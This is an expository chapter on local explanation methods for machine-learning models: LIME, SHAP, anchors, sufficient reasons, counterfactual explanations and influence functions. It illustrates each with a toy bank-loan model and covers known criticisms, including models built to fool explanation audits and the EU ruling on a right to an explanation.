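Liu and Yang conclude that reported problems need checking on the model and discoveries need checking on data. Checking a problem on the model often takes little effort. In the linear copy of the bank's model, an applicant with steady income, low debt and short tenure scores 0.575, below the approval threshold. A longer tenure would raise the score to 0.775, above the threshold, so the applicant appears to need one to get the loan. But a single query to the bank's own model shows that the applicant already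 scores 0.7 and is approved with the short tenure.

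## Scoring each feature's share in one decision

A linear copy of the bank's model makes errors because it uses the same weights for every applicant. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) keep the linear form but compute new numbers for each case. Each number, called an attribution, is one feature's share in one output.

The bank refuses the applicant with unsteady income, high debt and short tenure (A = B = C = 0), who scores 0.2. Depending on their settings, these tools can rank tenure first, rank it last or give it no share, even when the arithmetic is correct.

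### How LIME fits a linear model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to explain any classifier. It works as follows:

1. Describe the case as a list of yes-or-no items that people can understand, such as whether a word occurs in a text or whether a patch of a picture is visible.
2. Make many altered versions by switching items at random, for instance deleting words or greying out patches.
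3. Run the black box on every version and record the outputs.
4. Weight each version by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
5. Pick at most K items with Lasso, a regression method that sets many weights to exactly zero, and fit the weights of those items by least squares.

The result is the linear model g that minimises

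Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, z is an altered version, z′ is its yes-or-no description and π(z) is its closeness weight. Ω penalises complexity, and here it simply forbids more than K non-zero weights. Apart from π, this is the same objective as for a whole-model approximation.

LIME can quickly expose a bad model, even one with high test accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages it had not seen. For one message, the words with the most weight included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

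Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two limits. First, the yes-or-no items may be unable to express what the model uses. If a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", for example, no list of visible and hidden patches can explain the label. Second, if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case, no linear model will describe it well. They suggest measuring how well the linear model g fits the altered versions and showing users the result.

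The loan example shows why a good fit may not be enough. Suppose an analyst changes one feature of the refused applicant at a time. Steady income or low debt alone leaves the score at 0.2, while long tenure alone raises it to 0.4. The fitted weights for income, debt and tenure are 0, 0 and 0.2. They match all the sampled cases exactly, but they don't show that steady income and low debt together would raise the score to 0.7 and win the loan.

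If the analyst instead includes all eight kinds of applicant with equal weight, the result is (0.25, 0.25, 0.2), the same weights as in the linear copy of the whole model. An option between these extremes is to multiply a version's weight by r for each changed feature, as LIME's formula does when D is ordinary straight-line distance. Income and debt then each get 0.5·r/(1 + r), while tenure always gets 0.2. Tenure therefore ranks first if r is below 2/3 and last if r is above it, and the bank's model provides no reason to prefer any particular value of r.

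### Shapley values and the properties that single them out

SHAP replaces the neighbourhood with a rule from game theory. In the 1950s, Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. SHAP treats the features as the participants and divides among them the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output.

The calculation needs a value function, v(S), which gives the average output when only the features in the set S are known. For the refused applicant, with all eight kinds of applicant equally common, the values are:

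| Known about the applicant | Average score |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.425 |
| unsteady income | 0.3 |
| high debt | 0.3 |
| short tenure | 0.325 |
| unsteady income, high debt | 0.3 |
| unsteady income, short tenure | 0.2 |
| high debt, short tenure | 0.2 |
| all three | 0.2 |

We now reveal the features one at a time. Unsteady income lowers the average by 0.125 if it comes before high debt, but changes nothing if it comes after, because the applicant has already lost the 0.5 that requires both steady income and low debt. Both orders are equally likely, so income and debt each have a Shapley value of −0.0625. Short tenure lowers the average by 0.1 whenever it comes, so its Shapley value is −0.1. Tenure therefore ranks first, even though it cannot change the decision for any applicant.

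The general formula for feature i among M features is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|!·(M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named the method SHAP and justified it by three properties:

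- Local accuracy: the starting average plus all the attributions equals the model's output. Here 0.425 − 0.0625 − 0.0625 − 0.1 = 0.2.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs, its attribution does not fall.

"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" (2017) builds on a 1985 result in game theory to prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. LIME's usual settings don't produce Shapley values, so its attributions violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

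The theorem makes the attributions unique only after someone has chosen the value function v. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) point out in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* that each value function yields its own set of Shapley values.

### The baseline and the quantity explained

Choosing v means choosing which output to explain and which baseline to use, where the baseline is the population that supplies values for the unknown features. A loan officer who wants to know how the refused applicant differs from successful ones would use approved applicants as the baseline. If half of them have long tenure, their average score is 0.8 and the attributions become (−0.25, −0.25, −0.1), with tenure last. If the officer instead explains the decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal) using the full population as the baseline, tenure gets exactly zero.

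| Method | Income | Debt | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear fit to the score, single changes only | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Linear fit to the score, all eight cases | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Shapley values of the score, all applicants | −0.0625 | −0.0625 | −0.1 |
| Shapley values of the score, approved applicants | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.1 |
| Shapley values of the decision, all applicants | −0.125 | −0.125 | 0 |

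The linear fits measure what the applicant would gain from each advantage, so they are positive, while the Shapley values are negative because they measure the loss from lacking it.

None of the five rows is wrong, and the last is probably the most useful to an applicant who wants the loan. But software that explains a model's numerical score will produce something like the third row by default. A list of attributions is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which neighbourhood or baseline was used and what quantity was explained.

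When features are correlated, the scores also depend on how v(S) is defined. Lundberg and Lee define it as the average output among cases that share the known values. Suppose a different bank's model uses only income, and income is steady for exactly half the applicants, the same half that has low debt. Every applicant with high debt then has unsteady income, so under this definition a refused applicant's income and debt get −0.25 each, even though the model doesn't use debt.

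Treating the features as independent avoids this. Income then gets −0.5 and debt gets zero, which correctly describes the model. But the calculation includes applicants with steady income and high debt, who don't exist, and a model's behaviour on such cases may be arbitrary. Lundberg and Lee present independence as an optional simplification, but KernelSHAP assumes it by default, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which classifies these methods.

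### Computing the values with KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating v for every subset of features. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so software usually has to estimate the values or use a computational shortcut.

KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's original paper, works with any model. It turns subsets of features on and off, averages the black box's outputs over values for the missing features, and fits a linear model to the results, much as LIME does. The difference is in the weights. A subset S gets

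(M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) · |S| · (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. With ten features, a subset of one feature has 70 times the weight of a subset of five. For the empty and full subsets the formula gives infinity, so the fit has to match those two outputs exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that, over all subsets, this regression returns the Shapley values. In practice, KernelSHAP uses a sample of subsets, so its output is an estimate.

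If a linear model's features are independent, each feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, so no sampling is needed.

*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes TreeSHAP, a later extension of SHAP for tree-based models. In its basic form, when the algorithm reaches a question about an unknown feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by the share of training examples that took each branch. For the bank's two-question tree, with no features known, this gives 0.5·0 + 0.5·(0.5·0 + 0.5·1) = 0.25, the overall approval rate. TreeSHAP tracks all the subsets of features together as it moves down the tree, so the computing time doesn't double with every added feature.

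Researchers often combine many single-decision attributions into a ranking for the whole model. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) averaged the absolute SHAP values over all test samples for three models of where drug-carrying fat particles end up in the body, then built a consensus ranking across the models. For the bank's score, the same averaging gives 0.125 each for income and debt and 0.1 for tenure, which reverses the order for the refused applicant.

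### Instability between runs, inputs and retrained models

LIME and KernelSHAP both depend on random samples. Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise because distant samples count for less, but this helps only if the sample is large enough. Suppose one run on the refused applicant draws the original case, long tenure alone, low debt alone, and steady income with low debt. A linear model fits these four cases exactly with weights of 0.5 for steady income, 0 for low debt and 0.2 for long tenure, so income appears to matter and debt doesn't. If a second run draws steady income alone in place of low debt alone, the weights for income and debt swap. Weighting samples by closeness makes no difference here because both fits are exact.

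Thousands of samples would remove this problem for three features, but they cover only a tiny fraction of the possible versions of a text with hundreds of words.

Attributions can also change a lot between similar inputs. An applicant with steady income, high debt and short tenure gets the same score as the first applicant, 0.2, and is also refused. But the Shapley values of the score are now (0.0625, −0.1875, −0.1), so debt's share has tripled and replaced tenure's as the largest. This change seems right, because lower debt alone would now win the loan. Stable attributions are therefore not always better. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof by Fokkema and colleagues that attributions that vary continuously with the input can fail near a decision boundary, where the best advice to an applicant switches.

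Retraining causes a different kind of instability. If two features carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on the first, and another may produce an equally accurate model that relies mostly on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in this situation no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across models and put every pair of features in order. A faithful ranking must put the first feature above the second for one model and the second above the first for the other, so it cannot stay the same. The proof checker Lean has verified the four-line proof.

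If two features are perfectly interchangeable, two training runs will disagree about their order half the time. Reporting such features as tied, rather than ranking every pair, avoids this disagreement and loses little, since their order depended on chance in training.

### How often explanation methods disagree

Analysts often run several methods on the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use these tools at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always use more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Twenty-four thought that the raw numbers from different methods are not comparable. They instead looked at the top features, their order and their signs.

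Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures of agreement and applied them to six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP and four that use gradients. The predictions came from models of several types, trained on four data sets:

- COMPAS, with 4,937 defendants and 7 features
- German Credit, with 1,000 loan applicants and 20 features
- a corpus of news articles
- ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures

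Among the six methods, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants when explaining a neural network trained on COMPAS. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has more features. It was severe on the news articles, where most pairs agreed on both the word and its position for fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words.

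On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when both scored the same large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient methods that score individual pixels, barely agreed, with a correlation of 0.001.

Sampling noise is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues either increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing or used far more than earlier work recommends. Much of it probably arises because the methods compute different things. For the refused loan applicant, the gradient of the score is (0, 0, 0.2). Another of the six methods multiplies each of these slopes by the feature's value, which gives (0, 0, 0) because all three features are zero, and the Shapley values differ from both.

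But users rarely choose a method by the question it answers. In a follow-up survey, 86% of responses showed that practitioners either relied on arbitrary rules, such as a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle a disagreement.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, with an adjustable level of agreement. This could be useful if it leads to simpler models, but agreement alone is weak evidence that the explanations are right.

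### Models built to deceive the methods

Most altered versions of a real record look artificial, and a dishonest developer can exploit this. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that discriminate but whose explanations look harmless. Such a model contains a detector that separates real records from artificial ones. A lender's model could use race to decide on anyone whose record looks real and apply a harmless rule to everything else. LIME and KernelSHAP learn mainly from artificial records, so their explanations describe the harmless rule.

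This attack differs from fairwashing with a copy that looks fairer than the model, because the auditor runs a tool that has not been tampered with on the model in use. One defence is to test only realistic records, so that the detector has no unrealistic ones to pick out. But this means averaging over cases that share the known values, which gives credit to features the model never uses. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a different defence specifically against this attack.

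Popoola and Sheppard (2026) go further in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, arguing that post-hoc methods cannot, because of their structure, certify that a model's reasoning is fair. At the least, a LIME or SHAP report that shows no bias is very weak evidence of fairness when it comes from a developer with something to hide. An auditor can still compare outcomes for real applicants of different races without artificial records.

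### When attributions are no better than guessing

People often read attributions as answers to what-if questions. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example from clinical trials, where researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the result. They prove that such inferences can be no better than guessing for methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average over the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

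Completeness can make an attribution misleading even in a model whose only feature is income. Suppose income runs from 0 to 1, and an applicant with an income of 0.5 has a score of 0.5. Completeness forces income's attribution to equal 0.5 minus the average score. If people with other incomes have high scores and the average is 0.7, income gets −0.2. If the average is 0.5, income gets zero. In both cases, a little more income would raise this applicant's score. The attribution is misleading because it depends on the model's behaviour far from the applicant, while the question was about its behaviour nearby.

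The main theorem generalises this. Imagine a user who has to decide between two descriptions of the model near one case, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "it falls", and who sees only the attributions. Let sensitivity and specificity be the user's worst-case chances of being right when the first and the second description hold. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is what someone could achieve by tossing a coin without looking at the model.

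The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously within a neighbourhood of the case, and part of the baseline must lie outside that neighbourhood. Bilodeau and colleagues say the result extends to discrete features with more than a few values. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with a wide choice of behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this condition, but linear models don't. The theorem doesn't cover the example bank, whose features have only two values, or LIME, which isn't complete.

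To check whether models that produce the worst case are rare, Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages over a very simple class, models of the form axⁿ − x with a drawn from a bell curve. Under a mild condition on the baseline, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 was wrong for between a quarter and a half of these models.

They then ran experiments on five tabular data sets, including one on credit approval, and three image data sets. For each data set, they trained ten neural networks and examined 20 test cases per network, moving one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They used the attributions to judge whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did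 much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

Despite these results, Shapley values still correctly divide the gap between one case's prediction and the average prediction among the features. But that division isn't a guide to what to change, or proof that a feature has no effect.

### Shapley values and logical relevance

Researchers who use logic to explain models have raised a separate criticism. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) call a set of features sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the model's decision, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set from which nothing can be removed without losing that guarantee. For the refused loan applicant, unsteady income and high debt are each sufficient on their own, so both are relevant and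 tenure is irrelevant.

Explaining the decision instead of the score correctly gave tenure a value of zero, but Marques-Silva and Huang show that an irrelevant feature can still get a nonzero value. Their example has four yes-or-no features, and the output is 1 only if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. When all four features are 0, the output is 0. Fixing the last three at 0 guarantees this output whatever feature 1 is, and fixing only some of them doesn't, even if feature 1 is also fixed. Feature 1 is therefore irrelevant, yet its Shapley value is 0.1719, while the three relevant features get −0.1198 each.

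This happens because learning that feature 1 is 0 doubles the chance of an output of 1, from 3/16 to 3/8. The Shapley value reflects this shift in expectation, even though the other features rule out an output of 1 in this case.

They then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features, calculating exact Shapley values for every input:

| Problem | Functions with at least one affected input |
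|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets a non-zero value | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature gets zero | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks all the others | 1.90% |

The second problem affects about 10% of the inputs, and the last affects fewer than 0.2%. These figures don't show how often the problems arise in practice, because most of the functions look nothing like a model trained on data. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that misleading cases also exist for larger numbers of features, but it doesn't establish which kinds of function produce them.

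*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that disagreement between relevance and Shapley values is a problem even if the two measure different things. Some features are decisive for a prediction and still get a Shapley value of zero, which the paper argues would mislead people however they interpreted it. It adds that earlier advocates of Shapley values had promised more, including that features with equal influence get equal contributions.

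The objection seems partly right. A shift in expectation is a real quantity that someone may want to know. But few people will read a ranked list of features as a list of such shifts, so the criticism of how these rankings are used is valid.

### Better value functions and direct tests

One reply keeps Shapley's formula and changes the value function v. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) start from a model with two features, each either 0 or 1. The output is 1 whenever the first feature is 1. Otherwise it is 1.5 or −0.5, depending on the second. When both features are 1, the first alone guarantees the output, yet its ordinary Shapley value is 0, while the second feature's is 0.25.

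Their main alternative sets v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the same output, and to 0 otherwise. The first feature then gets 1 and the second gets 0. For the refused loan applicant, income and debt get 0.5 each and tenure gets 0. With this value function, a feature's attribution is zero exactly when it is irrelevant. For numerical outputs, the user still has to decide how large a change counts as a different output.

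Computing values with this guarantee is NP-hard even for some classes of model whose ordinary Shapley values are easy to compute. Létoffé and colleagues also offer a faster version, which runs the existing SHAP software on a yes-or-no output showing whether the model's output is the same as in the case being explained. They tried it on six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in total. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, and the faster version never did. However, the faster version has no guarantee, and it doesn't help with models like the four-feature example, whose output is already yes or no.

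Work on exact methods has continued. *The Explanation Game* (2025) proposes a rigorous way to compute corrected scores, and *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) compares logic-based scores with the SHAP tool. SHAP was faster, except on decision trees for which the comparison could not use TreeSHAP. Ordinary SHAP will probably remain the default for large models until exact methods match its speed.

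Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach, which is to decide what one wants to know and then query the model about it. Suppose the question is whether a change of up to 5% in one feature can move the output by more than 1%, and the output never changes faster than the input. By their formula, random testing with n queries finds such an effect with probability at least

1 − (1 − 0.4)ⁿ

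so five queries are enough for a 92% chance. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, they estimate about 20,000 queries for a chance above 90%.

For the refused loan applicant, the whole test takes seven queries. The bank still refuses the loan when any single feature changes, or when long tenure is combined with either steady income or low debt. It approves the loan once income and debt change together, and no list with one number per feature can express that condition.

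## Explaining one decision by a rule, a changed case or a training example

If-then rules can state combined conditions directly. For an applicant with steady income, low debt and long tenure (A = B = C = 1), the smallest rule that guarantees approval is "steady income and low debt". An applicant with none of the three (A = B = C = 0) may care more about what to change to get approved. A developer who suspects bad data might want to know which past borrowers most affected the score.

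### Anchors: rules that almost always hold

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), from the same team as LIME, argues that readers of a LIME explanation cannot tell which other cases it applies to. In a review that calls a film "not bad", for example, LIME may give the word "not" a positive weight, and a reader could wrongly apply that to a review that calls a film "not good". The paper therefore proposes explaining a decision by a rule with explicit conditions, such as "if 'not' and 'bad' both occur, the model predicts a positive review".

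A rule A is an anchor for a case x if x meets its conditions and

P( f(z) = f(x) | z meets A ) ≥ τ

Here f is the black box, z is a randomly altered case and τ is a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. The probability on the left is the rule's precision. The rule's coverage is the share of all random cases that meet its conditions. If several rules are precise enough, the method selects the one with the widest coverage.

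For the approved applicant with all three advantages, with the eight kinds of applicant equally common, the candidates are:

| Rule for "approve" | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| no conditions | 25% | 100% |
| steady income | 50% | 50% |
| low debt | 50% | 50% |
| long tenure | 25% | 50% |
| steady income, long tenure | 50% | 25% |
| low debt, long tenure | 50% | 25% |
| steady income, low debt | 100% | 25% |
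| all three | 100% | 12.5% |

A real model has too many possible rules to list, so the search starts from the empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most promising rules at each step. It estimates each rule's precision by querying the black box, concentrating its queries on the rules whose ranking is still uncertain. The rule it returns meets the precision threshold with high probability. Ribeiro and colleagues generated each explanation in a few seconds to a few minutes.

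One model predicted which loans on the Lending Club website would go bad. A credit score of 649 or less was enough to anchor the prediction "bad loan". For a borrower with a score between 649 and 699, the anchor for "good loan" also required a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000.

Researchers tested anchors on three data sets (income, reoffending and loans), using three types of model on each. Simulated users who applied an anchor wherever its conditions held predicted the model's output correctly 93.4% to 99.7% of the time. Those who applied a LIME explanation to every case were right 65.7% to 81.0% of the time. This comparison disadvantages LIME, because a LIME explanation only describes how the model behaves near one case. When the researchers restricted LIME to cases where it could match the anchors' precision, neither method consistently covered more cases.

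They also asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict a model's outputs, and let them answer "I don't know". On the income data, students who had seen one anchor were right every time they made a prediction, compared with 68.3% of the time for those who had seen one LIME explanation. The anchor group also took less than half as long, but made a prediction in only 43% of cases, compared with 89% for the LIME group. On the reoffending data, the two groups were about equally accurate.

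Anchors work worst near a decision boundary, where almost any change reverses the output. The model gave one man in the income data a probability of only 0.57 of earning over $50,000, and his anchor had nine conditions, including his age group, race, occupation and country, so it applies to hardly anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a LIME explanation may be more useful in such cases. Anchors are still a common baseline for comparing explanation methods, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

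A precision of 95% also leaves room for important exceptions. Suppose that 96% of a bank's applicants have low debt, whatever their income. "Steady income" alone then has a precision of 96% and passes the test, with wider coverage than the full rule. It is wrong for the applicants with steady income and high debt, and it does not show them that debt matters. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves more generally that an anchor with less than perfect precision is uninformative if the model may be a decision tree of any depth, because the model can behave in any way and still reach the required precision. An anchor becomes informative if its precision is perfect or the tree's depth has a known limit.

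### Sufficient reasons: rules without exceptions

A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that guarantees the decision, with none to spare. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, compute one as follows:

1. Write the model as a set of logical or arithmetic constraints, and fix every feature at its value in the case.
2. Free one feature, and have a solver search for an input that matches the features still fixed but gets a different decision.
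3. If no such input exists, leave the feature free. Otherwise fix it again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other feature.

For the applicant with all three advantages, letting income vary produces at least one applicant whom the bank refuses, so the rule must include income. The same is true of debt. Letting tenure vary produces no refusals, so the rule is "steady income and low debt".

For the applicant with no advantages, the answer depends on the order in which the procedure frees the features. It ends with "high debt" if it frees income first and "unsteady income" if it frees debt first. Both answers are correct and equally short.

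A decision by a larger model can have far more sufficient reasons. Suppose a bank has ten requirements, and an applicant can meet each one in either of two ways. An applicant who meets all ten in both ways has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sufficient reasons for the approval. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) shows how to compute a single formula that captures all of them in time proportional to the size of the model, but the method works only for models already converted into a suitable logical circuit.

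Exact rules can also be used to check approximate ones. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) checked anchors for boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. On two of their five data sets, more than 99% of the anchors failed for at least one possible input, and on two others more than 80% did. These figures overstate the problem, because anchors allow exceptions by design and some of the inputs that break them may never occur in practice.

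But one of their examples involves a real record. A small model that sorts animals by type classified a pit viper as a reptile, and the anchor for that decision was "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins". A toad in the same data meets all four conditions, yet the model classifies it as an amphibian. The exact rule has six conditions (no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail) and no exceptions.

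To give this guarantee, the solver needs the model's full description, so someone who can only query the model cannot use this method. The computation can also be very slow. The procedure above makes only one solver call per feature, but each call may be hard. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is harder still. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) links the task to a known hard problem on graphs, even for a single decision tree. For random forests, *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) places it in a class that researchers believe to be harder than NP.

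Guaranteed explanations have been hardest to produce for neural networks. *FAME* (2026) uses approximate reasoning to produce them for a ResNet, a common type of image network, on a set of small pictures where exact methods would take too much computation. Its explanations may include more pixels than necessary, and it measures how far they could be from the minimum. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) instead restricts the network to a sum of parts that each use a few features, so standard optimisation software can search for the shortest explanation.

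Sufficient reasons also show what it takes to reverse a decision, because a change has to remove all of them. The refused applicant has two, "unsteady income" and "high debt", so changing only one leaves the other as a reason to refuse. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) defines a necessary reason as a minimal set of features whose change would remove every sufficient reason, here income and debt together. It adds that changing these features doesn't always reverse the decision, since the new case may get the same decision for a different reason.

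### Counterfactual explanations: the smallest change that reverses a decision

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling people what change would have reversed a decision. In their example, a lender refuses someone with an income of £30,000 and tells them that £45,000 would have been enough. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and they argued that none of these requires knowing the model's internal logic.

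To find a counterfactual x′ for a case x, they minimise

λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance from the original case. The number λ sets how much missing the desired output matters compared with staying close. The program raises λ until the output is near enough to the target.

Take the applicant with no advantages, a target score of 0.6 and a distance equal to the number of changed features. The options worth comparing are:

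| Change | Score | Quantity to minimise |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.2 | 0.16λ |
| long tenure | 0.4 | 0.04λ + 1 |
| steady income and low debt | 0.7 | 0.01λ + 2 |

When λ is below about 8, the formula selects no change. Between about 8 and 33, it selects long tenure, which raises the score but not enough to get the loan. It selects steady income and low debt only when λ is above 33. A program that stops raising λ too soon would therefore give this applicant useless advice, so it should check that the decision has changed before stopping.

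The choice of d matters as much. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network on a data set known to produce bias against black students. It predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then searched for the changes that would give each student an average prediction. For one black student, three distance measures gave these answers:

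| Distance measure | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| (actual student) | 3.3 | 28.0 | black |
| squared differences | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| squared differences, scaled by each feature's spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
| absolute differences, scaled by each feature's spread | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

The grade average of 5.3 is above the usual US maximum of 4. Wachter and colleagues recommend the measure that divides each absolute difference by the feature's typical distance from its median. It tends to leave most features unchanged, so the result is easier to read.

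A student can't act on advice to change race, but the counterfactual is still valuable as evidence, because it shows that the model treated this student differently on account of race. A counterfactual that doesn't mention race is not evidence that race didn't affect the score. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, even though the same network scored them.

Several counterfactuals can also be equally close. The applicant with all three advantages would lose the loan by losing either steady income or low debt, and the formula gives no basis for choosing between the two. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactuals, found by starting the search from different points. This seems sensible, but somebody still has to choose which to show, and a lender could leave out any that would embarrass it.

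The formula also changes features independently, although in real life changing one feature can change others. Suppose a stricter bank uses the same score but requires 0.8. It refuses an applicant with unsteady income, low debt and long tenure, who scores 0.4. Steady income would raise the score to 0.9, so the counterfactual changes only income. But if the applicant gets steady income by taking a new job, tenure becomes short, the score rises only to 0.7 and the bank refuses again. Wachter and colleagues knowingly leave out such causal links because an accurate causal model is hard to build and explain.

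Retraining can have the same effect. Suppose the original bank refuses the applicant with no advantages, who then spends a year gaining steady income and low debt. If the bank has meanwhile retrained its model and raised the threshold to 0.8, the applicant's new score of 0.7 is no longer enough. Counterfactual advice is especially likely to fail in this way because it is based on the smallest change that would alter the decision, which tends to put the applicant only just over the threshold. A bank could ask for a safety margin or promise to honour its advice for a fixed time, though either would leave someone worse off.

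### What EU law requires after an automated refusal

Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The EU's highest court has since interpreted the law differently. In that case, C-203/22, a mobile phone operator refused a woman in Austria a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The firm told her little beyond a score and that it had weighted some socio-demographic data equally. According to an Austrian court, that information even suggested that her credit was very good.

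In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, so that she can understand which data it used and contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. A company that invokes trade secrets must give the protected information to the competent authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot automatically rule out access in such cases.

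The judges also said the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. This supports counterfactual explanations, but it doesn't make a single one adequate in every case. If the example bank told the refused applicant only that steady income and low debt would have led to approval, the applicant would not learn that the score also uses tenure. On a strict reading of the duty to show which data the company used, that omission would be a gap.

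### Influence functions: tracing an output to training examples

A rule or a counterfactual describes a finished model. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) instead ask how an output would differ if one training example had been missing. The direct test is to delete the example, retrain the model and compare the outputs. Repeating this for thousands of examples usually takes too much computation, so they estimate the result from the trained model.

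Let θ be the model's parameters, n the number of training examples and L the loss, meaning the size of the model's error on an example. Removing example z changes the parameters by approximately

(1/n) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

and changes the loss on a test case x by approximately

(1/n) · ∇L(x)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how strongly the other examples keep the parameters near their trained values. For a network with a million parameters, H would have a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang calculate the products they need without writing out the matrix.

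Suppose the bank's score of 0.2 for applicants with no advantages came from averaging the records of ten such borrowers, two of whom repaid. The loss is half the squared error, so H is 1 and the gradient for a borrower who repaid is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The formula predicts that removing this borrower would lower the score by 0.08. The score would actually fall from 2/10 to 1/9, or by about 0.089.

The derivation assumes that training has found the single best set of parameters on a bowl-shaped loss surface, and neither assumption generally holds for deep networks. Koh and Liang first tested the estimates on a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits, where they closely matched the results of actual retraining. They then tried a small neural network that had not finished training. For the 100 most influential examples, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86. They limited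 the network to 2,616 parameters because they had to retrain it repeatedly, so this encouraging result is weak evidence about networks with millions or billions of parameters.

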